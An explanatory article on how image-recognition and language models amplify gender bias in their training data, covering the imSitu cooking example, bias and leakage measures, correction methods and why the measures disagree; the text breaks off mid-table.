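# How machine learning models amplify gender bias in their training data

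## What it means for a model to amplify a bias

Women fill 67% of the cooking roles in a widely studied set of training photographs, but 84% in the output of a model trained on them.

A model amplifies a gender bias when its output shows a stronger association with gender than its training data does. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported this result, which became the standard example of bias amplification. "Bias" here is a statistical term, meaning that an activity, object or occupation appears with one gender more often than with the other in a dataset. The term doesn't imply that the association is wrong or harmful. Photographs of maternity wards, for example, would have a very strong gender bias that nobody would object to.

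Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that a model repeats a skew in its data, that it exaggerates that skew, and that it exaggerates a skew in the world. The third can be true even when the model copies its data perfectly.

### From photographs to answers

Much of the early evidence comes from photographs that people have labelled with what they show. In imSitu, the collection with the cooking pictures, one label names the activity and others name who or what fills each role in it, so "woman" may be the label for the person cooking. A model learns from many pairs of pictures and labels, called the training data, as an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to bring its answers closer to the labels. Researchers then test the model on other labelled pictures, called held-out test data, because it could do well on its training pictures just by memorising them.

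Held-out pictures, which the model was not trained on, also help measure amplification. If they come from the same pool as the training pictures, women should make up about the same share of the people cooking in both sets. Zhao and colleagues rely on this assumption when they compare the share of women in the training labels with the share in the model's labels for held-out pictures. If the assumption holds, a gap much larger than chance would produce comes from the model.

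The model does not go straight from a picture to a word. It computes a score $s_i$ for each possible answer $i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With only two possible answers, and scores of 1.2 for "woman" and 0.5 for "man", the probabilities come out at about 67% and 33%.

Two common methods turn these probabilities into a single answer. A hard prediction takes the most probable option, so a picture with these scores always gets the label "woman". Sampling draws an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it gives "woman" about two times in three. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate how much this choice can affect the results. They imagine pictures of female healthcare workers that give no clue to whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse, and a training set with twice as many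 nurses as doctors. From the same probabilities, hard predictions label every woman a nurse, while sampling labels a random two thirds of them as nurses, matching the proportion in the training data.

Programs that label pictures normally use hard predictions because these are right more often than sampled ones. Chatbots usually sample. Image generators start from random noise, so one prompt yields many different pictures, and researchers count the women and men in a large batch.

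### Reproducing, amplifying and dampening

In a hypothetical training set, 60 of 100 photographs of bakers show women and 40 show men. A model trained on this set then labels 100 new photographs of bakers from the same pool.

Suppose the training photographs show 100 bakers, 60 of them women. If the model then labels 60 of 100 bakers as women, it reproduces the bias in its data. If it labels 75 as women, it amplifies the bias by 15 percentage points. If it labels 52 as women, it reduces the bias by 8 points, and if it labels 30 as women, it reverses the bias, since most bakers are now labeled as men. Amplification is always measured in the direction the training data lean. If the training photographs had shown 40 women and 60 men, a model that labeled only 25 bakers as women would amplify the bias.

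Researchers usually calculate amplification by subtracting the bias in the training data from the bias in the model's output. A positive result means amplification, zero means reproduction, and a negative result means dampening. Use of this calculation has spread well beyond photographs. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, applies it to the gap in scores between groups of students.

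An amplification score of zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, which may be very biased, as Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) stress in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) note in *Directional Bias Amplification* that a model with perfect accuracy would score zero however lopsided its data were. In a labelling task, then, a model amplifies bias when too many of its mistakes fall on the side that the training data already favour.

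An amplification score near zero does not mean that a model treats groups fairly. The same paper examines predictions for two racial groups from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It reports almost no amplification, yet the tool wrongly marked people as high risk at very different rates in the two groups. The training labels for tools of this kind come from arrest records, which reflect the effects of past policing, so matching them is a poor goal.

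### Compared with what?

The baker example shows amplification relative to the training data. Two other common reference points are real-world statistics and an even split between women and men. Suppose the model labels 70% of bakers as women.

| Reference point | Women among bakers | What an output of 70% amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | Amplification by 10 points |
| Real-world statistics | 75% | Dampening by 5 points |
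| Even split | 50% | A lean towards women of 20 points |

All three rows describe the same output. If women instead make up 70% of the bakers in the training photographs and 55% of the bakers in the workforce, an output of 70% matches the training data exactly but overstates women's real share by 15 points. The photographs already contained that exaggeration, and the model did not add to it.

Wang and Russakovsky tested which pronouns FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences, supplied for various occupations, and scored the same outputs against several reference points. On their scale, 0.1 corresponds to an average shift of ten percentage points. The model scored +0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", +0.037 (with a margin of error of 0.031) against Wikipedia, which is part of the text the underlying model learned from, and −0.125 against US labour statistics.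 Depending on the reference point, then, the model strongly exaggerates gender bias, slightly exaggerates it, or reduces it.

Only a comparison with the training data tests amplification in the strict sense, because it separates what the model adds from what it received. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, describe the two main comparisons as answering different questions. Comparing output with training data shows whether the model reflects its data, while comparing output with the world shows how well the data and the model together reflect reality. The second comparison matters a great deal to anyone who uses the system, but it doesn't show where an exaggeration arose.

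Many public claims about amplification nevertheless rest on the second comparison. The Gradient's *A Brief Overview of Gender Bias in AI*, written for a general audience, opens by stating that models often exaggerate gender biases "from the real world". Research papers also use the word this way. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the genders that language models associate with places, notes that men make up about a third of nursing-home residents in the United States, while the models gave men an average probability of 2.2% in that setting. The study calls this gap amplification. It may also be amplification in the strict sense, but if the training text already greatly underrepresents men among nursing-home residents, some or all of the gap was in the data.

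How much a model appears to amplify bias also depends on which real-world statistics it is compared with. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of several versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, compares the share of women among generated "cleaners", 8 to 20%, with an official American figure of 46%. That figure is a weighted average of two occupations, janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) and maids and housekeepers (about 89%). The models show too few women compared with either occupation, but the gap shrinks to between 9 and 21 percentage points if "cleaner" is taken to mean a janitor. The country matters as well, so *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared its image generators with both American and global labour data. Some exaggerated the gender skew in the workforce and others reduced it.

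Researchers use such figures largely because they lack access to the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data were among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least. Open data do not solve the problem by themselves, because images collected from the web come without a record of who is in them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had to use automatic labelling on a public collection of some 400 million captioned images. They labelled almost 200 million pictured people by perceived gender, or as unclear. They point out that earlier studies had used labour statistics as a stand-in.

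### How the data record gender

Every percentage above depends on a person or program having sorted people into women and men. In imSitu, annotators judged gender from the picture. MS-COCO, the other collection that Zhao and colleagues used, labels people but not their gender, so they took gender from each picture's five captions. They counted a picture as showing a woman if any of its captions contained the word "woman", and discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both genders.

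The people in the photographs hardly ever supplied these labels. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) observe in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that most annotations are stand-ins based on an annotator's perception, and that most research has treated gender as binary. In this literature, "woman" means a person whom an annotator, a caption writer or a program took to be a woman.

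Labelling people as men or women by appearance leaves out nonbinary people and mislabels anyone whose appearance misleads the annotator. Inferring gender from captions also excludes mixed groups and any picture whose captions all use neutral words such as "person" or "chef". Adding a third label helps little. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave an automatic labeller the option "nonbinary", and the labeller applied it to 332 of 5,675,715 people in generated images. That count is hard to interpret because a picture shows how a person looks, not how they identify. Seshadri and colleagues used only two genders and warn that inferring nonbinary gender from appearance risks misrepresenting people. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators instead recorded "perceived gender presentation" as predominantly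 feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown. These labels still depend on an onlooker's judgement, but they make clear that they describe appearance rather than identity.

The number of categories can also change the result. When Wang and Russakovsky counted "they" as a third pronoun in their even split, FitBERT's score fell from 0.137 to 0.091, although its output was the same.

Annotators also judge gender from the scene around a person, which is a more awkward problem for the study of amplification. *REVISE* (2020), which describes a tool for finding biases in image collections, reports that annotators seem to default to "male" when they cannot make out a person's gender. They did so most readily in scenes of parks and outdoor sports fields, where they chose "male" 2.9 times as often as "female". Some of the association between sport and men in such data may therefore come from the annotators'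 guesses, which a model trained on the labels also learns. Automatic labelling has a similar weakness. When Girrbach and colleagues checked 648 images by hand, their program and the human annotators never assigned opposite genders, but the program sometimes inferred a gender from clothing or other context where the humans had answered "unclear".

### Why not simply copy the proportions?

Amplification is puzzling even with clean labels and the right reference point, because training pushes a model to fit its data. If two thirds of the cooks are women in training pictures that give no clue to the cook's gender, the model minimizes its average penalty on such pictures, under the usual training penalty, by giving "woman" a probability of exactly two thirds. A model that has learned its data well should therefore reproduce the proportions it was trained on.

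Seshadri and colleagues call it a paradox that a model can exaggerate a bias in the data it was trained to reproduce. In their example, women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in 10% of the images of engineers that the model generates. They attribute much, but not all, of this amplification to differences between the training captions and the prompts.

Hard predictions account for another part of the amplification, since they discard the less likely answer every time, but they don't explain all of it. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) examined the model's probabilities on the imSitu task before they were turned into hard predictions. To the researchers' surprise, the probabilities were already more skewed than the training data, by 3.2 percentage points on average,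 and they left the reason as an open question. Two years later, Hall and colleagues still described the question of when and why amplification occurs as "largely unanswered".

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, ask what share of women an engineer should put in the training data so that an image generator shows women in each profession at the rate recorded in labour statistics. They write that matching the training data to that rate is not enough, and that no existing training method produces the desired result.

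## Cooking photographs: comparing training labels with predictions

The cooking figures come from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who trained models on two collections of labelled photographs and then tried to reduce the amplification they found. Their paper won the best long paper award at EMNLP 2017, a large conference on language processing. Later researchers have reused their measure, rerun part of the experiment and criticised both.

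### The labelling task

imSitu, the collection with the cooking pictures, was new at the time. Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016), in *Situation Recognition*, built it to test programs that fill in these roles as well as naming the activity. For cooking, the roles include the agent (the person doing it), the food, the container, the tool and the place. The labels for one picture read woman, vegetable, pan, spoon and kitchen. The full collection has 126,102 pictures of 504 activities, each with its own verb.

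The researchers found the pictures by taking phrases containing each verb from a large database of English text and entering them into Google's image search. Crowd workers kept the pictures that showed the activity, and three workers then filled in the roles for each one. The 67% share of women among the cooks therefore reflects what an image search returned, not who cooks in the world. The workers also kept pictures that showed only part of the person, so a pair of hands over a pan could qualify. One of the main explanations of amplification depends on such pictures, because they give little clue to gender.

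Zhao and colleagues dropped the many verbs that have little to do with people, such as "wagging", which left 212 of the 504 verbs and roughly 60,000 pictures. Researchers still use imSitu to study gender bias because few sets of real photographs record both an activity and a gender. For example, *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) tests its models on 20,792 imSitu pictures of 200 activities.

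The parallel test used about 25,000 pictures from MS-COCO. The model had to list the objects in each picture and give the gender of the person in it. Zhao and colleagues kept the 66 of the 80 kinds of object that appeared with a man or a woman at least 100 times in the training pictures.

### How the model chooses its labels

Both models are conditional random fields, which score a whole set of labels together instead of choosing each label separately. In the imSitu model, an image-recognition network first turns the picture into a list of numbers. From these the model computes one score for each verb, and one for each noun in each role of that verb. The total for a complete description is the sum

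$$f(y,i) = s(v,i) + \sum_{(e,n)} s(v,e,n,i)$$

where $i$ is the picture, $y$ the description, $v$ its verb, and $n$ the noun in role $e$. The model converts these totals into probabilities with the same kind of formula as before, and its hard prediction is the description with the highest total.

The model scores "woman" as the agent of cooking separately from "woman" as the agent of coaching. Each score includes a constant that doesn't depend on the picture, so the constants for cooking can reflect the fact that most cooks in the training pictures were women. Suppose these constants favour "woman" over "man" by 0.7, which roughly corresponds to a two-to-one ratio. If the visible evidence in a blurry picture favours "man" by 0.3, the model answers "woman". In a clear picture of a man, the visible evidence would easily outweigh the constants.

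People build models this way because context helps. If the activity is cooking, a half-hidden utensil is quite likely to be a spatula. Yatskar and colleagues found that scoring everything together raised the accuracy of object recognition by 8.6 percentage points over a model that recognised objects alone. In the slides of their talk, Zhao and colleagues give "Good for accuracy" as the reason amplification happens.

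### The bias score and the average

To measure the gender bias of an activity or object, Zhao and colleagues count how often it occurs with each gender. The bias score of an activity or object $o$ towards a gender $g$ is

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of pictures in which the two occur together. Pictures with no gendered label don't count. They compute the score once from the training labels, written $b^*$, and once from the model's labels for held-out pictures, written $\tilde b$. For cooking and "man", $b^*$ is 0.33 and $\tilde b$ is 0.16. The scores for "woman" are therefore 0.67 and 0.84, and the amplification is 0.17.

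Zhao and colleagues describe the same result confusingly in their abstract, where they write that cooking is "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in the training set and that the model amplifies this disparity to 68%. Both numbers are differences in percentage points between women's and men's shares (roughly 67 minus 33, and 84 minus 16). Read literally, "33% more likely" would mean about 57 women for every 43 men, but the training pictures contain twice as many female cooks as male ones. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, restate the result as women cooking twice as often as men in the data and three times as often in the predictions. The second figure is too low, because a split of 84 to 16 is more than five to one.

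The mean amplification over a whole collection is

$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o\,:\,b^*(o,g)>1/2}\big(\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\big)$$

where $|O|$ is the number of activities or objects. The condition under the second sum picks out the gender with more than half of the training pictures, so that a shift towards the majority always counts as positive. Serving, for example, leaned slightly towards women in the training data, with a score for men of 0.402. In the predictions that score fell to 0.122, an amplification of 0.280. Tuning (as of an instrument) went from 0.878 for men to 1.000, so the model gave it no female agents at all, an amplification of 0.122. Averaged over just cooking, serving and tuning, the result would be about 0.19.

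Those three are striking cases, and the average over all 212 verbs is much smaller.

| | imSitu verbs | MS-COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 212 | 66 |
| Leaning towards men in training | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Mean amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Mean amplification where the training score exceeds 0.7 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| Share amplified, as published | 45.75% | 65.67% |

Amplification was stronger for verbs and objects that were already heavily skewed towards one gender in the training data, even though their scores could increase less. A score of 0.9, for example, can rise by 0.1 at most. The scores for keyboards and computer mice each shifted more than 0.1 further towards men, while those for knives, forks and spoons shifted further towards women.

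The published share of amplified verbs, 45.75%, is hard to reconcile with other numbers from the same experiment. The slides put the share of amplified verbs and objects at about 70%. The paper also counts 154 verbs whose score changed by more than 0.05 in either direction. If the model amplified only 97 of the 212 verbs, it must have shifted at least 57 others by more than 0.05 in the opposite direction. The 97 would then need an average amplification of about 0.14 to produce the overall mean of 0.050. That is possible, but the 45.75% seems more likely to be a mistake.

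### How much the cooking figure can support

Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for any of these numbers. For a single verb, the margin depends on how many pictures the model labelled as that activity with a man or a woman as agent. The paper doesn't report this count, but other figures allow a rough estimate. The results above come from the development set, a held-out fifth of imSitu's pictures. A fifth of 60,000 pictures, spread evenly over 212 verbs, would be about 57 per verb. The full development set has 25,200 pictures for 504 verbs, or 50 per verb. Wang and colleagues, who followed the same set-up, counted 7,730 development pictures with a male or female agent, or about 36 per verb if they used the same 212 verbs.

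With 57 pictures, the 95% margin of error around a 16% share of men is about 9.5 percentage points either way. With 36 pictures, it is 12 points, so that share could be from 4% to 28%. The training share is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from perhaps 115 to 170 pictures. Together, these uncertainties give the 17-point gap a margin of 12 to 15 points. The model probably amplified the bias for cooking, but the true amount could be anywhere from under 5 points to around 30.

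Cooking was also picked from 212 verbs as an example. If the model had no tendency to amplify bias and every verb had the same two-to-one skew as cooking, chance alone would still move between two and six of the verbs as far as cooking moved. Anyone looking for a good illustration would tend to find one of these, so the 84% is weak evidence of amplification by itself.

The predicted score covers the pictures that the model labelled as cooking, not the pictures that show cooking. In the original tests on all 504 activities, Yatskar and colleagues' model named the right verb only about 32% of the time. Part of the rise from 67% to 84% could therefore come from pictures of women doing something else that the model mislabelled as cooking. The score doesn't separate these errors from mislabelled male cooks.

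The average over all the verbs is much more reliable than the figure for a single verb, because chance errors on different verbs largely cancel out. If a typical verb has a standard error of 6 to 9 points, the mean of 212 verbs has a standard error of about half a point and a 95% margin of error of roughly one point. The mean amplification of 5 points is far larger than that margin. On imSitu's test set, a second set of held-out pictures, the mean was 4.2 points, about as close to the first result as expected.

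This margin accounts only for chance in which pictures were sampled. Training is also partly random, so two models trained in the same way can be equally accurate but differ in their bias. Wang and Russakovsky found that measures of amplification often vary a lot between such runs, and they recommend training several models and reporting the spread. In their survey of recent fairness papers, 25 of 48 gave results without error bars.

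A later rerun suggests that such differences matter. Jia and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, trained the same type of model on imSitu with the same data settings. Its hard predictions amplified bias by 9.7 points on average, nearly twice the 2017 figure, and 173 verbs moved by more than 5 points, compared with 154 before. Picture sampling cannot explain a difference that large, so something in the training must have changed the result. The rerun strengthens the case that this type of model amplifies gender bias on imSitu, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

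### Correcting the predictions

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce amplification without retraining the model. They set limits on the gender ratio of each activity, counted over the whole set of pictures to be labelled:

$$b^* - 0.05 \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+W} \;\le\; b^* + 0.05$$

Here $b^*$ is the training score for men, $M$ is the number of pictures that the model labels as showing a man doing the activity, and $W$ is the same number for women. For cooking, the model must label between 28% and 38% of these pictures as showing a man.

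Finding the best labels for thousands of pictures at once, under hundreds of such limits, is a very large computation. The researchers therefore use Lagrange multipliers, which turn each limit into an adjustable penalty on the scores. Each multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. With made-up numbers for cooking, a round of the procedure goes like this:

1. The model labels every picture in the usual way. Say it labels 50 as cooking, 8 with a man and 42 with a woman.
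2. The procedure checks the limits. Since 28% of 50 is 14, the labels are 6 men short.
3. It raises the multiplier for that limit by 0.1 times the shortfall, from 0 to 0.6.
4. It changes the scores for all pictures by the same amounts: "man cooking" gains 0.43 and "woman cooking" loses 0.17, which moves them 0.6 closer together or further apart.
5. The model labels every picture again. Where "woman" had led "man" by less than 0.6, the label now changes to "man", unless a different activity has overtaken both.

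The rounds continue until the labels meet every limit or 100 rounds have passed. If the labels overshoot, the multiplier comes down again. The procedure never uses the correct answers for the new pictures.

On the test sets, it reduced mean amplification by 40.5% for verbs and 47.5% for objects.

| Test set | Mean amplification | Outside the limits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, before | 0.042 | 149 of 212 verbs | 24.14% |
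| imSitu, after | 0.025 | 102 of 212 verbs | 24.01% |
| MS-COCO, before | 0.040 | 38 of 66 objects | 45.40% |
| MS-COCO, after | 0.021 | 16 of 66 objects | 45.38% |

The accuracy figures for the two collections use different measures, so they can't be compared. Within each collection accuracy hardly changed, which makes sense for a method that first changes the predictions the model was least sure of. The imSitu measure gives credit for a correct noun in any role, but only if the verb is right too. Each activity has about 3.5 roles, so a number of wrong genders could have little effect on the score.

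For cooking, the correction raised the share of men from 16% to 20%, well short of the 28% minimum. Almost half of all verbs were still outside their limits after the correction. The method did worst on verbs with only a slight skew in the training data. Zhao and colleagues think this is because it applies the same adjustment to every picture, while some of the bias lies in what the pictures show. Jia and colleagues later applied similar limits to the model's probabilities. This removed nearly all the amplification in the probabilities but only 30.9% of it in the hard predictions, where amplification fell from 0.097 to 0.067.

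The method also has a practical drawback. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image captions, points out that it needs the entire test set at once and assumes that the new pictures have the same gender mix as the training pictures. A program that describes one photograph at a time for a blind user has no set of pictures to balance its answers across. If someone ran the method on photographs from a cookery course for men, it would push the labels towards two thirds women, and every label it changed from man to woman would be wrong.

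A much simpler correction worked better on the MS-COCO results. Using the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released, Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the model labelled 75.6% of the pictures as showing a man, when only 71.2% did. They moved the cut-off between "man" and "woman" so that the predicted share of men matched the true share on a separate set of pictures. This reduced mean amplification on the test set from 0.040 to 0.001, while the original correction reduced it to 0.021.

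Most of the objects lean towards men in the training data, so a general surplus of "man" labels counts as amplification for most of them. This suggests that the average for MS-COCO mostly reflects a model that predicted "man" too often, rather than anything specific to keyboards or snowboards. Such a surplus can't explain why knives, forks and spoons moved towards women, or why the same model moved serving and cooking towards women and tuning towards men in imSitu. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving a mean near zero.

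## How amplification is measured, and why the measures disagree

The 2017 measure counts an object as leaning towards men if men make up more than 50% of the people pictured with it. The model amplifies that bias if the share of men is even higher in the labels it predicts. This works well for a collection with equal numbers of women and men. But MS-COCO has about 2.5 times as many pictures of men as of women, so the measure counts some objects as leaning towards men even though they appear in a larger share of the pictures of women.

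### When one gender is more common overall

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures, 750 of men and 250 of women, and 100 of the pictures contain an umbrella. A model labels 1,000 similar pictures and gets every person's gender right.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 750 | 250 |
| With an umbrella, in the data | 60 (8%) | 40 (16%) |
| With an umbrella, according to the model | 50 (6.7%) | 50 (20%) |

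Men appear with 60 of the 100 umbrellas in the data, so the 2017 score for umbrellas is 0.60 towards men. But the data has three times as many men as women, so a woman in it is twice as likely as a man to have an umbrella. In the model's labels, a woman is three times as likely as a man to have one. The model has exaggerated the association between women and umbrellas, yet the 2017 score falls to 0.50, which counts as a 10-point reduction in bias.

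Wang and Russakovsky found that the 2017 measure recorded amplification as a reduction for ovens in MS-COCO. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens but about 71% of the people in the collection, so ovens are nearly twice as common in pictures of women. The model's labels lowered men's share by another 10 points, which strengthened the association between ovens and women. The same can happen with any object whose share of men lies between 50% and 71%. The published figure of 86.6% of MS-COCO objects leaning towards men therefore overstates how many have a real association with men. This objection does not apply to cooking in imSitu, where men are about 33% of the cooks, which is below both 50% and their 58% share of all the people pictured.

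The 2017 measure can also give very different scores to similar mistakes. For example, a dataset might have two groups of 50 people, with 40 painters in the first and 10 in the second. If a model misses all 10 painters in the second group, the first group's share of people labeled as painters rises from 0.80 to 1.00, an amplification of 0.20. If the model wrongly labels the 10 non-painters in the first group as painters, that share rises to 50 out of 60, or about 0.83, an amplification of only 0.03.

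### Two directions of influence

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement, directional bias amplification, compares each pairing of a gender with an activity or object (a "task", in their terms) with what chance would produce:

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|A|\,|T|}\sum_{a,\,t}\big(y_{at}\,\Delta_{at}-(1-y_{at})\,\Delta_{at}\big)$$

Here $A$ is the set of genders and $T$ the set of tasks. The switch $y_{at}$ is 1 if gender $a$ and task $t$ occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, that is, if $P(a,t)>P(a)P(t)$, and otherwise 0. It makes every shift that strengthens an existing association count as positive. The shift $\Delta_{at}$ has two versions, in which a hat marks a prediction:

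$$\text{gender to task:}\quad \Delta_{at}=P(\hat t\mid a)-P(t\mid a)$$

$$\text{task to gender:}\quad \Delta_{at}=P(\hat a\mid t)-P(a\mid t)$$

In the umbrella example, the share of women with umbrellas rises from 16% to 20%, which adds 0.040. The share of men with umbrellas falls from 8% to 6.7%. Men appear with umbrellas less often than they would by chance, so this fall also strengthens the existing association and adds 0.013. The average of the two is +0.027, so the measure correctly detects amplification. All of the amplification is from gender to task, because the model made no mistakes about gender.

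In the usual description of the cooking case, the model recognises cooking and then labels the cook as a woman too often, so the task influences the predicted gender. The 2017 figure can't confirm this, because it would also rise if the model wrongly labelled women as cooking, in which case gender would influence the predicted task.

Wang and Russakovsky separated the two directions for keyboards, one of the original examples of amplification in MS-COCO. Men made up 70% of people with keyboards in the training labels and 83% in the predictions. The model labelled only 0.20% of pictures of men with a keyboard, when the true figure was 0.32%, but it labelled 78% of the people pictured with real keyboards as men. The amplification therefore came from its gender predictions, which is consistent with its general tendency to label too many people as men. Men's share of the whole collection was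 also almost exactly 70%, so keyboards had hardly any association with men to amplify.

The keyboard example also shows a weakness of the directional measure. The switch $y_{at}$ is binary, so when a share is this close to the base rate, a few pictures can change whether the same shift counts as amplification or dampening.

In one experiment, masking the people in training pictures raised amplification in one direction and lowered it in the other. Wang and Russakovsky trained models on ordinary MS-COCO pictures, on pictures with visual noise over the people, and on pictures with the people fully masked, with five runs of each. Masking hides the person's gender, so the model has to guess it from the surroundings, and objects have more influence on that guess. Task-to-gender amplification therefore rose from 0.027 to 0.043 with noise and 0.049 with full masking. Gender also has less influence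 on which objects the model reports, so gender-to-task amplification fell from 0.001 to −0.004 and −0.005. The differences between the two kinds of mask were within the margin of error. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019 and did not show that gender's influence on the reported objects had weakened.

The directional measure also has drawbacks. It needs correct labels for the test pictures, whereas the 2017 measure needs only the model's predictions for them. Its two values are also on different scales in practice. If an object appears in 2% of pictures, the chance that a picture of a man or a woman contains it can't shift by many percentage points, while the share of men among its users can shift by dozens. A gender-to-task value of 0.001 therefore doesn't show that gender has little influence on the model.

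### Guessing gender from the labels

Developers can remove task-to-gender amplification by building a model that doesn't predict gender, which Wang and Russakovsky recommend wherever gender isn't strictly needed. But such a model can still predict handbags too often in pictures of women.

Wang and colleagues had earlier devised a test for such models, based on what they call leakage. They train a separate program, the attacker, to predict whether a picture shows a man or a woman without access to the picture itself. One version is given only the correct labels, such as "plate, fork, chair", and its success rate is the dataset leakage. The other is given only the recognition model's output for the same picture, and its success rate is the model leakage. The attacker gets equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time.

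In the umbrella example, an attacker that sees only the correct umbrella label does best by guessing "woman" when there is an umbrella and "man" when there isn't. With equal numbers of each gender, it is right 54% of the time, or 56.7% if it sees the model's label instead. The increase of 2.7 points equals the directional score of 0.027. The two measures agree here because there is only one yes-or-no label, but they differ when an attacker can combine dozens of labels.

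Random mistakes in a model's output would make gender harder to guess, so comparing an inaccurate model with perfect labels would understate amplification. Wang and colleagues correct for this by flipping correct labels at random until the labels are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, measured by F1 (a score that combines missed labels and false ones). They define amplification as the model leakage minus the leakage from these altered labels.

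One study tested networks that recognised objects in MS-COCO or activities in imSitu but did not predict gender. It then repeated the test after discarding training pictures until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men.

| Training pictures | Correct labels | Damaged labels | Model output | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, all | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
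| MS-COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, all | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

After balancing, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the attacker could still guess gender from the model's output 63% of the time on MS-COCO and 75% on imSitu. Amplification hadn't fallen. Balancing also left only about 6,200 of the 22,800 MS-COCO training pictures, and the model became less accurate.

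The researchers attribute this to unlabelled features, which nobody can deliberately balance. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of women and men cooking but has no label for children. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men across the whole collection, a model may treat a child as evidence of cooking and so label too many women as cooking. MS-COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object. Another of the researchers' tests fits this explanation. When they blacked out a box around each person in the imSitu pictures, the attacker still guessed gender correctly from the model's output 63% of the time.

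Most of the amplification in the full collections comes from the correction for accuracy. Without it, the gap would be 2.7 points on MS-COCO and 8.7 on imSitu. The correction makes almost no difference in the balanced collections, so those results are the stronger evidence.

The other feature, which is harder to discount, is that the attacker received only a yes or no for each correct label but received the model's predictions as raw scores, which contain far more detail. A score can reflect faint evidence of a handbag even when the model's final answer is "no handbag". Some of the gap may come from this extra detail, so high leakage doesn't prove that the model's final labels are more skewed than the training labels.

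The same correction can therefore reduce amplification by the 2017 measure but increase it as measured by leakage. The 2017 correction cut amplification on MS-COCO by almost half by the 2017 measure. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted objects and gender together, amplification measured by leakage rose from 12.9 to 13.2 points. The correction adjusts the final counts of women and men but leaves the other information in the output.

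### Several labels at once

A model can also learn associations between gender and combinations of labels. In imSitu, images of unloading show men more often than women, and so do indoor scenes, but images of unloading indoors show women more often. The men are mostly unloading packages outdoors, and the women are unloading laundry or dishes at home. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) extended both the 2017 measure and the directional one to every combination of labels that occurs in the data.

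Their measure also keeps opposite shifts from cancelling out, by averaging the sizes of the shifts and ignoring their signs. In a test on pictures of handwritten digits with coloured corner pixels, one association grew by 0.61 and another shrank by 0.60, so the 2017 measure gave a total of about zero. On real photographs, in a version of imSitu that they had balanced by gender for each single label, ordinary task-to-gender amplification was 0.7 points, but the average shift regardless of sign was 11.9 points.

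A measure that ignores the sign of each change gives the same score to a model that weakens every association by 10 points as to one that strengthens them all by 10. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang accept this, arguing that a shift in either direction can do harm, and suggest reporting the measure both with and without signs.

Chance errors are a more serious problem, because they too no longer cancel out. If a combination of labels appears in five test pictures and the true share of women is 60%, the share in those five will differ from 60% by about 17 points on average, even if the model makes no mistakes. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) raises this problem with rare combinations and proposes leaving them out or giving common combinations more weight. It also warns that the measure may count differences between the training and test pictures as an effect of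 the model.

### Five measures, one model

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, tried to combine the strengths of these measures. Like leakage, their measure, directional predictability amplification, depends on how well an attacker can guess. For the gender-to-task direction, the attacker knows the person's true gender and guesses the task, first as the correct labels give it and then as the model predicts it. If $\Psi^D$ is the attacker's success with the correct labels and $\Psi^M$ its success with the predictions, the score is

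$$\text{DPA}=\frac{\Psi^M-\Psi^D}{\Psi^M+\Psi^D}$$

The other direction swaps the roles of gender and task. The score lies between −1 and 1, keeps its sign, and works on balanced data. Dividing by the sum gives more weight to increases where there was little bias before. A rise from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, the maximum, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores 0.03.

The researchers trained an image-recognition network on MS-COCO pictures containing 12 kinds of object, then trained it again on the same pictures with a box covering each person. They applied all five measures to both versions, using the task-to-gender direction of any measure that has one.

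| Measure | Ordinary pictures | Person covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.000 | 0.015 |
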